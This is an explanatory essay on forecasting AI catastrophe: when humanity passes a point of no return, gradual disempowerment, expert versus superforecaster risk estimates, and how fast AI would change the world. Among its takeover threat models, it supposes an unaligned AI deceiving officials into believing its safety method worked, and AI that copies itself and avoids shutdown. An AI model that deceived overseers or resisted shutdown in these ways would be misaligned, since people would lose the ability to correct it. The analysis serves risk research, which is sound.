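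Kokotajlo's main reason is that faster economic growth and the point of no return may require different AI abilities, and may take different amounts of time to follow once those abilities exist. Suppose AI that could cause an economic boom arrives in 2029 but takes five years to spread, while AI that could bring about a point of no return arrives in 2030 and needs only one year. The point of no return then comes in 2031 and the boom in 2034. With other delays, the boom could come first or the two could coincide. Kokotajlo thought all three outcomes were possible, but saw a good chance that the point of no return would come years before growth picked up.

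Cost is one reason to expect that order. An AI that costs a million dollars a day to run is too expensive to replace most workers, but it could still become the power behind a political faction. Time is another reason, since companies need years to design products and build factories, whereas Cortés conquered Mexico in two years. An unaligned AI might not have to conquer anyone at first. If the method meant to make it safe had failed, it would only need to convince officials that the method had worked, and many respected people would probably already be telling them so. Growth could also come late if rival superpowers kept their best AI research to themselves instead of selling it.

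Kokotajlo thinks output is a poor measure of takeoff because people care about takeoff speed for other reasons. They want to know whether they will learn from smaller failures before a catastrophe, whether the most advanced AIs will differ from one another, and whether many projects will be close to the lead. They also wonder how alarmed people will be and how strange the world will have become. He would call a takeoff slow to the extent that the period before the first major potential point of no return includes warnings, varied AIs, widespread alarm and so on. He admits that this definition is imprecise but prefers it to a precise one that misses what matters.

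Economic output could be a misleading guide to when people lose their influence, in either direction. Kokotajlo imagines a human-level AI that costs $10,000 for each hour of thinking. It outmanoeuvres its opponents while hardly affecting the economy, and output later doubles in four years before it first doubles in one. Christiano's definition would make this a slow takeoff, although people lost their influence early and with little warning. In the opposite case, businesses take years to adopt new AI. People see plenty of warnings and profitable products before the point of no return, but growth then jumps from 3% to 300% a year, with no period of 30% growth in between.

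Kokotajlo also appealed to history. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, and it was already hard for anyone else to change that, but world growth didn't really pick up until around 1850. One commenter replied that growth was already unusual by 1700. Britain's population had grown by 0.14% a year between 1000 and 1500, which was fast by earlier standards, and by 0.39% a year from 1500 to 1700. Kokotajlo conceded that the history supported him less than he had thought. The commenter's figures for Spain, which conquered much of the Americas, support him better, since its population growth rose only from 0.11% to 0.13% a year.

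Large economic effects would give some warning, as people who expect a slow takeoff can point out, and a boom should make people take the danger more seriously. But the lack of a boom is much weaker evidence of safety, because it may only mean that adoption is slow. In 2026, for example, AI revenue growth was slowing even as METR found that progress at Anthropic had sped up. A boom would also give AI companies more money and political support, which could make it harder for governments to act on the warning than it would have been before the boom.

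A reader suggested watching the share prices of AI companies instead of world output, because share prices reflect the profits investors expect in the future. Kokotajlo agreed that this would be significantly better, though still not a great guide.

### Is there a single date?

A commenter on LessWrong objected that a point of no return exists only relative to the actions that could prevent an outcome. Suppose a net has to catch a falling one-kilogram ball, whose momentum grows by 9.8 units every second. If the net can hold 19.6 units, the point of no return comes after two seconds. If the net is twice as strong, it comes after four. Someone buying a net can't use the point of no return to decide how strong it should be, because that point depends on the net's strength.

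The commenter also doubted that people would lose real influence over the outcome at any identifiable moment. An AI takeover would happen on a particular date, but people lose their chances to prevent it gradually. A pessimist should think that humanity lost some of its chances when OpenAI launched, and some in 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener did not give up his other work to focus on alignment.

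Kokotajlo replied that he had defined the point of no return for a particular group, relative to its current influence, so earlier losses don't count. His essay had also said that the loss of control might take several years and might already have begun. Another commenter defended the single date as a toy model that reminds people their influence will shrink well before an AI kills anyone, and said that plans ignoring this make no sense. Kokotajlo was happy to call it a toy model in any revision.

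The more suddenly people lose influence over the outcome, the better a single date approximates when it becomes irreversible. A forecaster can plot this influence as a curve by estimating, for each year, the chance of a bad outcome if people make no further effort from then on, and the chance if they make the best effort they realistically could. The difference is their remaining influence. Suppose the two chances are 50% and 20% in 2026, a difference of 30 percentage points. If by 2030 their best effort would only reduce the risk from 50% to 38%, the difference is 12 points, and they have 40% of the influence they had in 2026.

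The middle column below continues this invented example. The right-hand column shows a world where people lose nearly all their influence within a few months of 2031.

| Year | Influence left if people lose it gradually | Influence left if people lose it abruptly |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 100% | 100% |
| 2028 | 80% | 98% |
| 2030 | 40% | 95% |
| 2032 | 10% | 3% |
| 2034 | 2% | 0% |

In the abrupt case, the point of no return falls in 2031 whether the forecaster defines it as losing half of today's influence or 90% of it. In the gradual case, it falls in 2029 under the first definition and 2032 under the second. A single date also doesn't show how much influence people lose by waiting. Under the 90% definition, the two cases reach the point of no return only about a year apart, yet people who do nothing until 2030 lose 5% of their influence in the abrupt case and 60% in the gradual one.

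Another commenter suggested that people might be able to do more later, because they are now trying to shape events they can't see. A year of research in 2029 might achieve more than a year in 2026 if researchers can by then study the AI that matters. But the curve itself should not rise unless events turn out better than expected, because people could decide now to start in 2029 anything they could start then.

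People can have little influence now without having lost it permanently. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses a scale of human agency from 0, for no meaningful influence, to 1, for strong influence. It defines disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost their influence and have no realistic way to restore it. People living under a dictatorship may be near 0 for decades and still overthrow it. The curve of remaining influence accounts for this by including what people could achieve by regaining power later.

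### Losing influence without a takeover

A single date for when the outcome becomes irreversible works best if people lose control abruptly. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control without any AI suddenly becoming far more capable or plotting to seize power.

"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that economies, governments and cultures have mostly served people because they needed people. Pay for labour makes up around 60% of US output and consumer spending around 70%, so businesses depend on people as both workers and customers. Governments need citizens to pay taxes and to serve as officials, soldiers and police, who can refuse orders. If AI can do all this work better and more cheaply, any firm or government that keeps relying on people will lose ground to those that don't. Workers would then gain little by striking. A government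 that lives on taxes from AI companies may care as little about its citizens' wishes as some oil-rich governments do.

Trying to fix one part of this problem can make another worse. If the state supports everyone who has lost a job to AI, people will depend on a state that no longer depends on them. If it protects people from manipulative AI content, it gains more power over what they see and hear.

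Economic growth would be an especially poor warning of this kind of danger. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish *relative* disempowerment, in which people stay well off but make a shrinking share of economic decisions, from *absolute* disempowerment, in which they struggle to afford land, energy and other necessities because AI systems can outbid them. People could pass the point of no return during the relative stage, when the economy is booming and few of them feel poorer. Kulveit and colleagues call the eventual loss "effectively irreversible" but don't say where the critical thresholds lie.

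In 2024 the AI researcher Andrew Critch gave a 50% chance, in addition to other risks, that humanity would gradually cede control to AGI in a way that leads to extinction. He put 40 of those 50 percentage points on humanity losing control between 2030 and 2040, with the last people dying between 2040 and 2050. A forecast that counted only extinction by 2040 would leave out nearly all of this risk, even though people would probably have lost control by then.

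A slow process can also become irreversible near its beginning. Bostrom pointed out in 2002 that human potential might erode over a long time, but that near-term choices could decide whether humanity starts on a course that inevitably leads to that outcome. People might not notice that they are making such a choice. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that humanity has no central authority that could decide to give up control. Instead, people and organisations delegate one task after another to AI, often for good reasons, and the effects add up.

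*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how real conversations with chatbots can disempower users, suggests how individual choices could affect society. People who work with AI may produce work that reflects their values less faithfully but still outcompete people who work alone. A growing share of important economic and cultural work would then drift away from human values. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) includes a similar future called "hot mess", in which AI turns out very badly for people but nobody can point to a single event or cause.

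Gradual damage could also end in a sudden collapse. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes *decisive* risk, in which an abrupt event such as a superintelligence seizing the world's resources ruins humanity's future, from *accumulative* risk, in which smaller harms weaken society until a shock causes a collapse it can't recover from. In the paper's example of accumulative risk, set in 2040, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and fake content has made rational public debate almost impossible. A cyberattack then cuts power across three continents. Markets crash, riots spread and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

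The collapse in this story happens on a specific date, but the point of no return could come earlier. If a shock of that size is likely every few years, people have to repair society before the next one arrives. It may be too late to recover, even while the power is still on, once repairs would take longer than the time between shocks.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ruining humanity's future. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and that Covid quickly disrupted economies and daily life everywhere. Covid shows that a shock can reach the whole world, but the world recovered, so it is poor evidence that a collapse would be permanent.

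Neither Kasirzadeh nor Kulveit and colleagues say when, relative to the arrival of human-level AI, their scenarios would become irreversible, but their descriptions and Kokotajlo's suggest a rough order.

| How people lose influence | When the loss becomes irreversible | What most people would notice then |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals are about to copy and release a superhuman AI | After human-level AI, but before the release | Very little |
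| Profits from AI block any slowdown | Possibly before human-level AI | A boom in AI products |
| Persuasion tools ruin public debate | Before human-level AI | Bitter politics |
| AI gradually replaces people in the economy and government | Probably after human-level AI, perhaps by decades | Prosperity |
| Accumulated damage leads to collapse | Before or after human-level AI, or without it | Repeated crises |

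Gradual replacement would probably come late, because AI would need time to spread after reaching human level. But Bostrom warned that early choices could settle the outcome before then.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks the gradual accounts by Kulveit and colleagues and by Kasirzadeh are both too smooth. He says they include feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that would hold the process back. For example, people may organise against AI and could redirect or reverse the trend. The expectation of very powerful AI might alone cause a major social conflict before such AI exists.

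Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but they expect competition to displace those who hold back from using AI. They also think governments might use AI to stop protests before the protests have any effect. If so, resistance will work best while businesses and governments still need people. Jedlička gives a good reason to doubt that people will lose their influence without resisting, but less reason to expect them to regain it later.

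### Irreversible outcomes and deaths

People could permanently lose control without dying, which is why Kokotajlo objected when Patel said he expected everyone to die within a few years. Christiano has also described loss of control as coming before any deaths. Fortune (2023) reported his concern that society might become unable to function without AI, leaving people vulnerable if a powerful AI then stopped acting in its creators' interest.

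In 2023 Christiano published separate probabilities for a takeover, for most people dying and for an irreversibly worse future. The last two covered the ten years after the arrival of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. He stated no time limit for the takeover estimate, but later said that almost all of that risk fell within the same ten years. The table shows how the estimates are related.

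| What goes wrong | Chance | Part in which most people die within the ten years |
|---|---|---|
| AI takes over | 22% | 11% |
| Most people die without a takeover, for instance in a more destructive war | 9% | 9% |
| People ruin the future in some other way, for instance by creating a permanent dystopia | 15% | None |
| Total | 46% | 20% |

Christiano therefore thought an irreversibly worse future was more than twice as likely as most people dying, so counting only deaths would leave out over half of the danger he saw. If AI did take over, he thought there was about an even chance that most people would survive the first ten years, mainly because AI systems might care about humans a little. One reader pointed out that some of the survivors might still die later because of the takeover. Christiano warned that his figures were very rough, and that he might say 33% one day and 66% the next.

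Another reader doubted that every future is either good or irreversibly bad. An immortal dictator could use AI to stay in power for a thousand years and then fall, after which humanity might do very well. That would be terrible for everyone living under the dictator, but it wouldn't be irreversible. A forecaster who wants to call it a disaster needs to say how long a bad situation has to last to count as one.

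By 2026 Christiano thought the danger was much closer. In September he warned of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" and said that most people could die (Semafor, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, 2026). In November, besides his estimate of about 10% for the coming year, he put the chance of a takeover within three years near 50% unless AI companies take proactive steps (EconoTimes, *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%*, 2026). This may be the 50% that Mowshowitz gave without a deadline.

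Christiano's earlier 22% estimate of the chance of a takeover assumed realistic efforts to prevent one, while his new estimate of nearly 50% assumes that companies fail to act. In 2023 he also suggested a 50% chance if there was no policy effort at all to avoid a takeover. That condition is closer to the new one, though not quite the same, and under it his estimate has hardly changed. The timing has changed a great deal, from within about ten years of powerful AI, whenever that arrived, to within three years of November 2026. The evidence he gave for changing his view also concerns speed. Constantin reports that he pointed to METR's findings and to hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic had produced in about a month.

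## Do forecasters disagree about how large the risk is, or about when it falls?

Two people who give very different odds of an AI catastrophe by a given date may disagree about how dangerous AI is, or only about whether the danger will come before that date. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people with strongly opposed forecasts and gave them eight weeks to work out why they differed. By the end, the eleven "concerned" participants had a median forecast of a 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, while the median of the eleven "sceptics" was 0.12%. But when the researchers asked about a wider set of severe harms over the next thousand years, the medians were 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics.

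*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, calls the project an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find evidence that would change their minds. Of the eleven sceptics, nine were superforecasters, generalists with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and two were experts. In a tournament the year before, all eleven had given AI less than a 1% chance of causing human extinction by 2100. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended many of them.

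The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. They argued on a forum and met in pairs on video calls, where each had to summarise the other's view. They also looked for "cruxes", questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their forecasts for 2100. The best crux was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would, on average, shrink the gap between the forecasts of a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

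Eight weeks of argument barely changed the forecasts. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them credited the political reaction to AI that spring, not the sceptics' arguments. Each side could summarise the other's case well, so Rosenberg and colleagues doubt that misunderstanding explains the gap.

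Their main question counted an event as an existential catastrophe only if it caused extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. A collapse meant either fewer than a million people alive or world output below $1 trillion a year. An AI takeover that left a hundred million people living in a working economy would not count. One concerned participant cut their forecast from 65% to 55% after giving more weight to futures in which AI takes over but people survive.

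### Changing the outcome and changing the date

At a participant's suggestion, the researchers added a survey about other outcomes and longer periods. The "severe harms" in the table are AI causing extinction, AI cutting the population to less than half its 2023 level, and AI pushing median well-being below 4 on a ten-point scale. (In the median country, people then rated their lives at about 5.7.)

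| What AI does, and by when | Sceptics | Concerned | Gap in percentage points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% | 20 | 167 |
| Kills over 60% of people within five years, by 2100 | 1% | 32% | 31 | 32 |
| Causes at least one severe harm by 2100 | 7.6% | 35% | 27 | 4.6 |
| Causes at least one severe harm within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% | 10 | 1.3 |

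A longer period raises a probability even if nobody changes their mind about AI. Suppose the sceptics' 30% came from the same small risk each year for a thousand years. The chance of avoiding harm would be 0.7 over the whole period and 0.7 to the power of 77/1000, or about 97.3%, over the 77 years from 2023 to 2100. The risk by 2100 would then be about 2.7%. The shorter period could therefore explain a drop from 30% to 2.7%, but 0.12% is another 22 times lower.

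The sceptics expected more of the risk early on than an even spread to 3023 would imply, and did not make up the difference by expecting most of the harm in later centuries. They gave severe harms a 7.6% chance before 2100, 12% between 2100 and 2200, and 20% between 2200 and 3023. (These add up to more than 30% because the median for each period can come from a different person.) That is about a tenth of a percentage point a year until 2200 and a quarter of that afterwards. Their risk looks spread out only when compared with the concerned group's, which was 35%, 3% and 1% for the same periods.

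Most of the remaining drop in the sceptics' estimate therefore comes from narrowing the outcome. With the end date fixed at 2100, they gave 7.6% to any severe harm but only 0.12% to an existential catastrophe. They mainly feared very low well-being, giving a 4% chance that people would cause it by misusing AI, for instance to run a surveillance state, and 2.5% that it would happen without anyone intending it. They gave 1% to the loss of half the population and only about 0.06% to extinction. The concerned group gave about 15.5% to extinction, 5% to the loss of half the population and 3% to very low well-being. The two groups' similar totals for the next thousand years may therefore refer to different events.

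The date matters more than the outcome if you measure the change in percentage points, but less if you measure it as a ratio. The earlier end date accounts for about 22 of the 30 percentage points between the sceptics' highest and lowest figures. However, it divides the risk by only four, while the narrower outcome divides it by more than sixty. Percentage points are better for comparing how much harm each group expects. The ratio better shows how differently the groups think about extinction, which the sceptics considered extremely unlikely this century.

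Ezra Karger, who co-wrote the study, said in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), that both groups were concerned about AI but had "strong disagreements about the timing of that concern". He is largely right about the wider set of harms, because the gap shrinks from 27 points to 10 when the period grows to a thousand years. His interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, went further and took the sceptics to mean that they were not confident things would go well and just expected things to take longer to go badly.

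Her reading fits the sceptics' forecasts less well, because they gave a 70% chance that none of the severe harms would happen in the next thousand years. The survey didn't ask about existential catastrophe over that period, and the sceptics' answers are consistent with very different levels of risk. Before 2100, existential catastrophe makes up less than 2% of their risk of severe harm. If that share stayed the same, their thousand-year risk of existential catastrophe would be about 0.5%. If it rose to the concerned group's share, 20 out of 35, the risk would be about 17%.

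### Why the sceptics said 2450

Both groups expected "powerful AI" by 2100, meaning AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. The sceptics gave this a 90% chance and the concerned group 88%. But the median date for when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, and have at least as much power over humans as humans had over other species in 2023, was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics.

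Rosenberg and colleagues studied the sceptics' written reasons and interviewed three of them to find out why they expected such a long gap. Several of these reasons concern speed. Even if AI can do 95% of cognitive work, a "long tail" of important tasks may still need people, as has happened with self-driving cars. Physical skills, which AI would need to gain control of resources, may come much later than cognitive ones. AI may also run out of useful training data. Two sceptics said they would change their views if AI could learn from sensory data much as people do.

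These obstacles could plausibly last decades, but it is hard to see why they would last 350 years. Even Timothy B. Lee, who doubts that robots will spread quickly, gives a median estimate of fifty years for AI that could do without people altogether.

The sceptics also gave reasons to think that displacement might not happen at all. AI might remain a tool, as the internet has. It might act on its own but share human values, or stay under the control of people or other AIs. People and AI might gradually merge, which would make the question hard to answer. Civilisation might collapse because of AI, recover, and then control AI or choose not to build it. Three of the sceptics answered "never", which implies that they thought displacement less likely than not.

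A median of 2450 therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the typical sceptic expected four centuries of slow change. A forecaster might give a 40% chance that AI displaces humans by 2100, a 40% chance that it never does, and spread the other 20% evenly between 2100 and 2800. Their chance of displacement would reach 50% in 2450, even though they think it quite likely this century and have no particular reason to expect it around 2450. When a forecaster thinks an event may well never happen, a small change in that probability can move the median by centuries. The sceptical median also rests on only ten answers, because one sceptic skipped the question. The Forecasting Research Institute lists the gap between powerful AI and displacement as something future research should explain.

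The two groups also disagreed sharply about a nearer-dated event, the world economy growing by more than 15% in some year before 2070. The median forecast was a 43% chance in the concerned group and 2% among the sceptics. The sceptics' highest forecast, 11.2%, was below the concerned group's lowest, 15%. Because both groups forecast the same event by the same date, this is a real disagreement about how soon AI could transform the economy.

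Agreeing about growth might not have brought their risk forecasts closer together. Across both groups, ten people thought such growth would make an existential catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make one less likely, and four saw no difference. One concerned participant thought a boom would show that people had learned to control very capable AI, while another thought it would show that AI had become powerful enough to do great harm.

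### Disagreements that more time would not remove

Disagreement about whether human-level AI will arrive by 2100 explains very little of the gap. If an existential catastrophe requires powerful AI, dividing each group's forecast by its probability that powerful AI arrives gives the risk if it does arrive. This raises the sceptics' forecast from 0.12% to 0.13% and the concerned group's from 20% to 23%. The year of arrival could still matter, since powerful AI built in 2095 would have little time to cause a catastrophe by 2100. But the groups also gave reasons for their forecasts that are unrelated to dates.

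One disagreement concerns what AI would want. The sceptics argued that few of the countless possible goals require killing everyone. They said an AI might be indifferent to people, find cooperation easier than violence, or pick up human values from its training data. The concerned participants replied that an AI with almost any goal would benefit from more resources, which people also use, and that people could threaten it by building rivals. They added that it might kill people as a side effect of some enormous project. If the sceptics are right, a superintelligence in 2500 may be no more likely to want humanity dead than one in 2050.

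The groups also disagreed about how hard it would be to kill everyone. The sceptics gave an existential catastrophe a 0.12% chance and the death of more than 60% of people a 1% chance, so some of their confidence probably comes from the difficulty of reaching people in remote places. But the concerned group put the chance of more than 60% of people dying at 32%, so the groups also disagreed about how likely most people are to die.

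The two groups also expected different responses from society. Many sceptics thought that people would notice the danger and act. The sceptics gave a 20.4% chance that people would build powerful AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely, whether by choice, because of the cost or for some other reason. The concerned group gave this a 4% chance.

One concerned participant thought the two sides calculated the risk differently. In this account, sceptics multiplied the probabilities of all the events needed for humanity to die out, while concerned people multiplied the probabilities of everything that would have to go right for humanity to survive. Either method can produce a confident answer. If extinction requires six steps and each has a one-in-three chance once the earlier ones have happened, the risk is about 0.14%. If survival requires three safeguards to work and each has a 93% chance of working,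 the risk is about 20%. Neither calculation includes a date. To choose between them, the two sides would have to agree on whether extinction or survival depends on more things that might not happen.

Rosenberg and colleagues link this to a broader difference in outlook. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps, while the concerned group started from the extinction of many other species after humans arrived. In a comment on the institute's summary of the study, one reader suggested that the concerned group needs longer arguments only because it predicts a break with the past. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, whatever the reason for making them. That is a good reason to be cautious about the concerned group's conclusion, but it doesn't justify a figure as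 low as 0.12%, because the sceptics' own case also depends on predictions about how society and AI systems will behave decades from now.

### What "p(doom)" leaves out

People who discuss AI risk often ask each other for their "p(doom)", the probability that AI leads to disaster. Many answer with a single number and no end date, which can convey little. The sceptics, for example, could truthfully have answered 0.12%, 7.6% or 30%, depending on what counts as doom and when the period ends.

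A forecast of doom needs an end date as well as a precise definition. Someone who thinks there is a 0.2% chance of disaster every year, forever, should give about 5% for the period from now until 2050, 14% until 2100 and 86% for the next thousand years. Over longer periods the probability approaches 100%, so anyone who gives a much lower figure for "ever" must expect the danger to fade, perhaps because people learn to build safe AI.

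The concerned group did seem to expect that. It placed almost all its risk of severe harm before 2100, so its estimate would be 35% by 2100 and 40% over a thousand years. The sceptics' estimate is four times as large over the longer period. An unspecified end date therefore matters most when comparing people who expect a short, dangerous transition with people who expect a long-lasting risk.

A forecast can cover a set period after an event instead of ending in a fixed calendar year. Christiano's 2023 estimates mostly covered the ten years after powerful AI arrives, so someone who expects powerful AI in 2095 could agree with all of them and still give a low risk by 2100.

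The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) has clearer end dates. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the institute asked its expert panel how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of people die within five years. The experts gave separate answers for a slow scenario, in which AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and a rapid one, in which it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks by then.

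| Catastrophe by | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 |

The institute reports that a catastrophe is about five times as likely with rapid progress as with slow progress. That ratio holds for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 it is more than twice as large. The end date changes the forecast more than the scenario does. With rapid progress, the risk by 2100 is ten times the risk by 2030, while the risk by 2100 is only five times as large with rapid progress as with slow. Headlines giving "experts' p(doom)" as 1% and as 10% could both be based on the same people's answers to the same survey.

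Superforecasters aren't always the less worried group. In the same survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about a much smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median superforecaster gave it a 70% chance and the median expert 62%. Assuming such an event happens at all, both groups gave even odds that it would happen by 2035. The experts' forecasts therefore imply roughly a 31% chance of one by 2035, half of 62%.

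A single probability also hides how much of it comes from ignorance. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a die that has a star on one side and might have stars on three others. The chance of rolling a star is at least one in six, but could be as high as four in six. CSET suggests reporting both numbers, calling the lower one "belief" and the higher one "plausibility". Both would still need an end date, and they would probably be especially far apart for a forecast that runs for a thousand years.

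### How far to trust the forecasts

The researchers chose participants for their opposing views, so the 170-fold gap doesn't measure how much experts and superforecasters usually disagree. In the institute's larger 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100 and the median superforecaster 0.38%, an eightfold difference. Final forecasts also varied widely within each of the small groups, from 0.0001% to 2% among the sceptics and from 2.4% to 55% among the concerned participants. The most worried sceptic was much closer to the least worried concerned participant than to the typical sceptic.

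Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown they can forecast technology well over such long periods. Most of the evidence on forecasting skill comes from geopolitical questions that closed within two years. Some experts have done better than simple historical averages over 25 years, but the survey covered a thousand years, about forty times as long. Its answers for that period are better evidence of how these 22 people thought about AI than of what will happen to humanity. They do show that many of the sceptics took the risk seriously. One called a 1% risk high, and another saw no reason for governments to respond differently to a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity than to a 25% chance.

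The journal *Risk Analysis* published a peer-reviewed version of the study, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025). The new subtitle refers to the limits of adversarial collaboration, whereas the original mentioned its "potential and pitfalls".

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 questions from the 2022 tournament whose answers were known by mid-2025. The tournament had 169 participants, including those who later became the sceptics. Both superforecasters and experts had underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters had given an average chance of 9.7% to the results AI achieved on four benchmarks, and the experts 24.6%. The superforecasters had expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and the experts in 2030, but AI systems reached that standard in July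 2025.

This is a reason to distrust the superforecasters' slower timelines, but a much weaker reason to distrust their risk forecasts. The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as climate technology and nuclear weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute found no significant link between participants' accuracy and their views of the risks by 2100. Someone can underestimate how fast AI will improve and still be right that it won't try to kill everyone. Faster progress should worry the sceptics more if they expected AI to take a long time to become dangerous than if they expected it to stay under control.

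More recent forecasts also suggest that experts and superforecasters now differ little about when human-level AI will arrive. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), both groups gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Here AGI means AI that outperforms the top tenth of professionals on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. Assuming that most of the panel does agree before 2100, the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

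Those years assume that the panel will agree by 2100, which has an 80% chance in the experts' forecast. On that assumption, the experts put the chance at 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, which is about 40% and 60% overall. Their overall chance therefore reaches 50% in about 2057. Quoting 2050 without that assumption makes their forecast sound about seven years earlier than it is.

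## How long would capable AI take to change the world outside the laboratory?

According to Ajeya Cotra, many people who are unworried by AI risk expect AGI soon but a transformed world much later. They can therefore agree with the AI Futures Project about when capable AI will arrive and still see no emergency. The Forecasting Research Institute's sceptics, whose median date for AI displacing humans is 2450, are an extreme example of people who expect a long wait.

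Some of this wait may come from a weak definition of AGI. In Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, Cotra observes that people with the shortest timelines, of one or two years, tend to forecast a milder kind of AGI. Suppose someone expects AI that can handle most office tasks in 2027, AI that can automate science in 2035 and superintelligence in 2036. The same forecast implies a nine-year takeoff to superintelligence if "AGI" means the office AI, but a one-year takeoff if it means the AI that automates science.

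Cotra therefore measures takeoff by progress in physical technology. Her baseline is the average pace of progress over the last 20 years in fields such as batteries, materials, industrial chemistry, robotics and spacecraft. She supposes that in 2028 AI becomes able to do all the intellectual work of the scientists in these fields, and asks how many years of progress at the baseline pace the fields would make in each calendar year after that.

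People who expect a fast takeoff think AI will automate AI research and become vastly superhuman within months. They expect physical technology to hardly improve during those months, because the progress is all in software. They think the resulting AI will then need only months, weeks or days to create technologies that would have taken people centuries. In a slow takeoff, AI also improves AI, but machines must take over the physical work of making AI as well. Change is more gradual, and physical progress speeds up before AI has fully automated the scientists' work, but the world still becomes unrecognisable within years. Cotra suspects that most sceptics expect no takeoff at all. They think AI might make research modestly faster, or merely prevent it from slowing down.

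The numbers below are invented to illustrate the three cases. They give the old-pace years of progress that physical technology makes in each period.

| Time after AI automates the scientists' thinking | Fast takeoff | Slow takeoff | No takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| First six months | 1 | 2 | 0.6 |
| Next six months | 50 | 4 | 0.6 |
| Second year | 500 | 20 | 1.2 |

In the first six months, the fast-takeoff world looks more ordinary than the slow-takeoff world. Cotra chose to focus on physical technology because it shows how takeoff would feel to people outside AI companies. She notes that AI's cognitive abilities would rise rapidly but smoothly throughout the fast case. People who watched only factories and shops would get very little warning of a fast takeoff and could easily mistake its beginning for no takeoff.

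In *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander forecasts how long after AGI there will be an AI that could advance technology by a century in one year if someone gave it control of labs and factories. He gives a 25% chance that it will take less than two years, a 50% chance of less than ten and a 75% chance of less than fifty. He sees one obstacle that intelligence might not remove. People usually find the next technology by tinkering with the current one, so if each advance takes more than a year to spread, even a brilliant AI could not fit a century of them into a year. But he adds that people discovered more between 2025 and 2026 than in the century before 4000 BC, so very large speed-ups must be possible. His forecast assumes that the AI already controls the labs and factories, so it excludes any time people take to hand them over.

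### Why Narayanan and Kapoor expect decades

The best-known case for a long wait is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They deny that AGI is a milestone. Their examples of "normal" technologies include electricity and the internet, so they expect AI to change the world profoundly. They think the change will take decades because a technology has to go through four stages, each with its own limits on speed.

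| Stage | What happens | Example from software | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers find methods that make AI more capable | Large language models | Limited hardware, and researchers crowding around popular ideas |
| Innovation | Developers turn capabilities into products | Coding agents | Unreliability, costly mistakes and unwritten knowledge |
| Adoption | People and firms decide to use the products | Programmers learn to work with agents | Habits and the time it takes to learn |
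| Diffusion | Use spreads, and organisations, laws and norms change to suit it | Companies might write their own software instead of buying it | The need for many people to change together |

Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument holds however fast AI methods improve. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they wrote that it was strange that many people became interested in their view after finding OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointing in 2025. They had never predicted that AI would stop improving, so a disappointing model was no evidence for their view. For the same reason, they don't think a breakthrough should count against it.

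Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting which defendants will reoffend. Most still relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods. A sepsis prediction tool made by the health software company Epic shows why hospitals might be cautious. It seemed accurate in the company's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Its predictions were based partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, when a warning is useless because the doctor already suspects it.

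Even safe technologies can take decades to produce large gains. When electricity became available, factory owners replaced their steam engines with electric motors and gained little. Large gains came only after they had rebuilt their factories around the production line and changed how they hired, trained and managed workers. That was about 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station.

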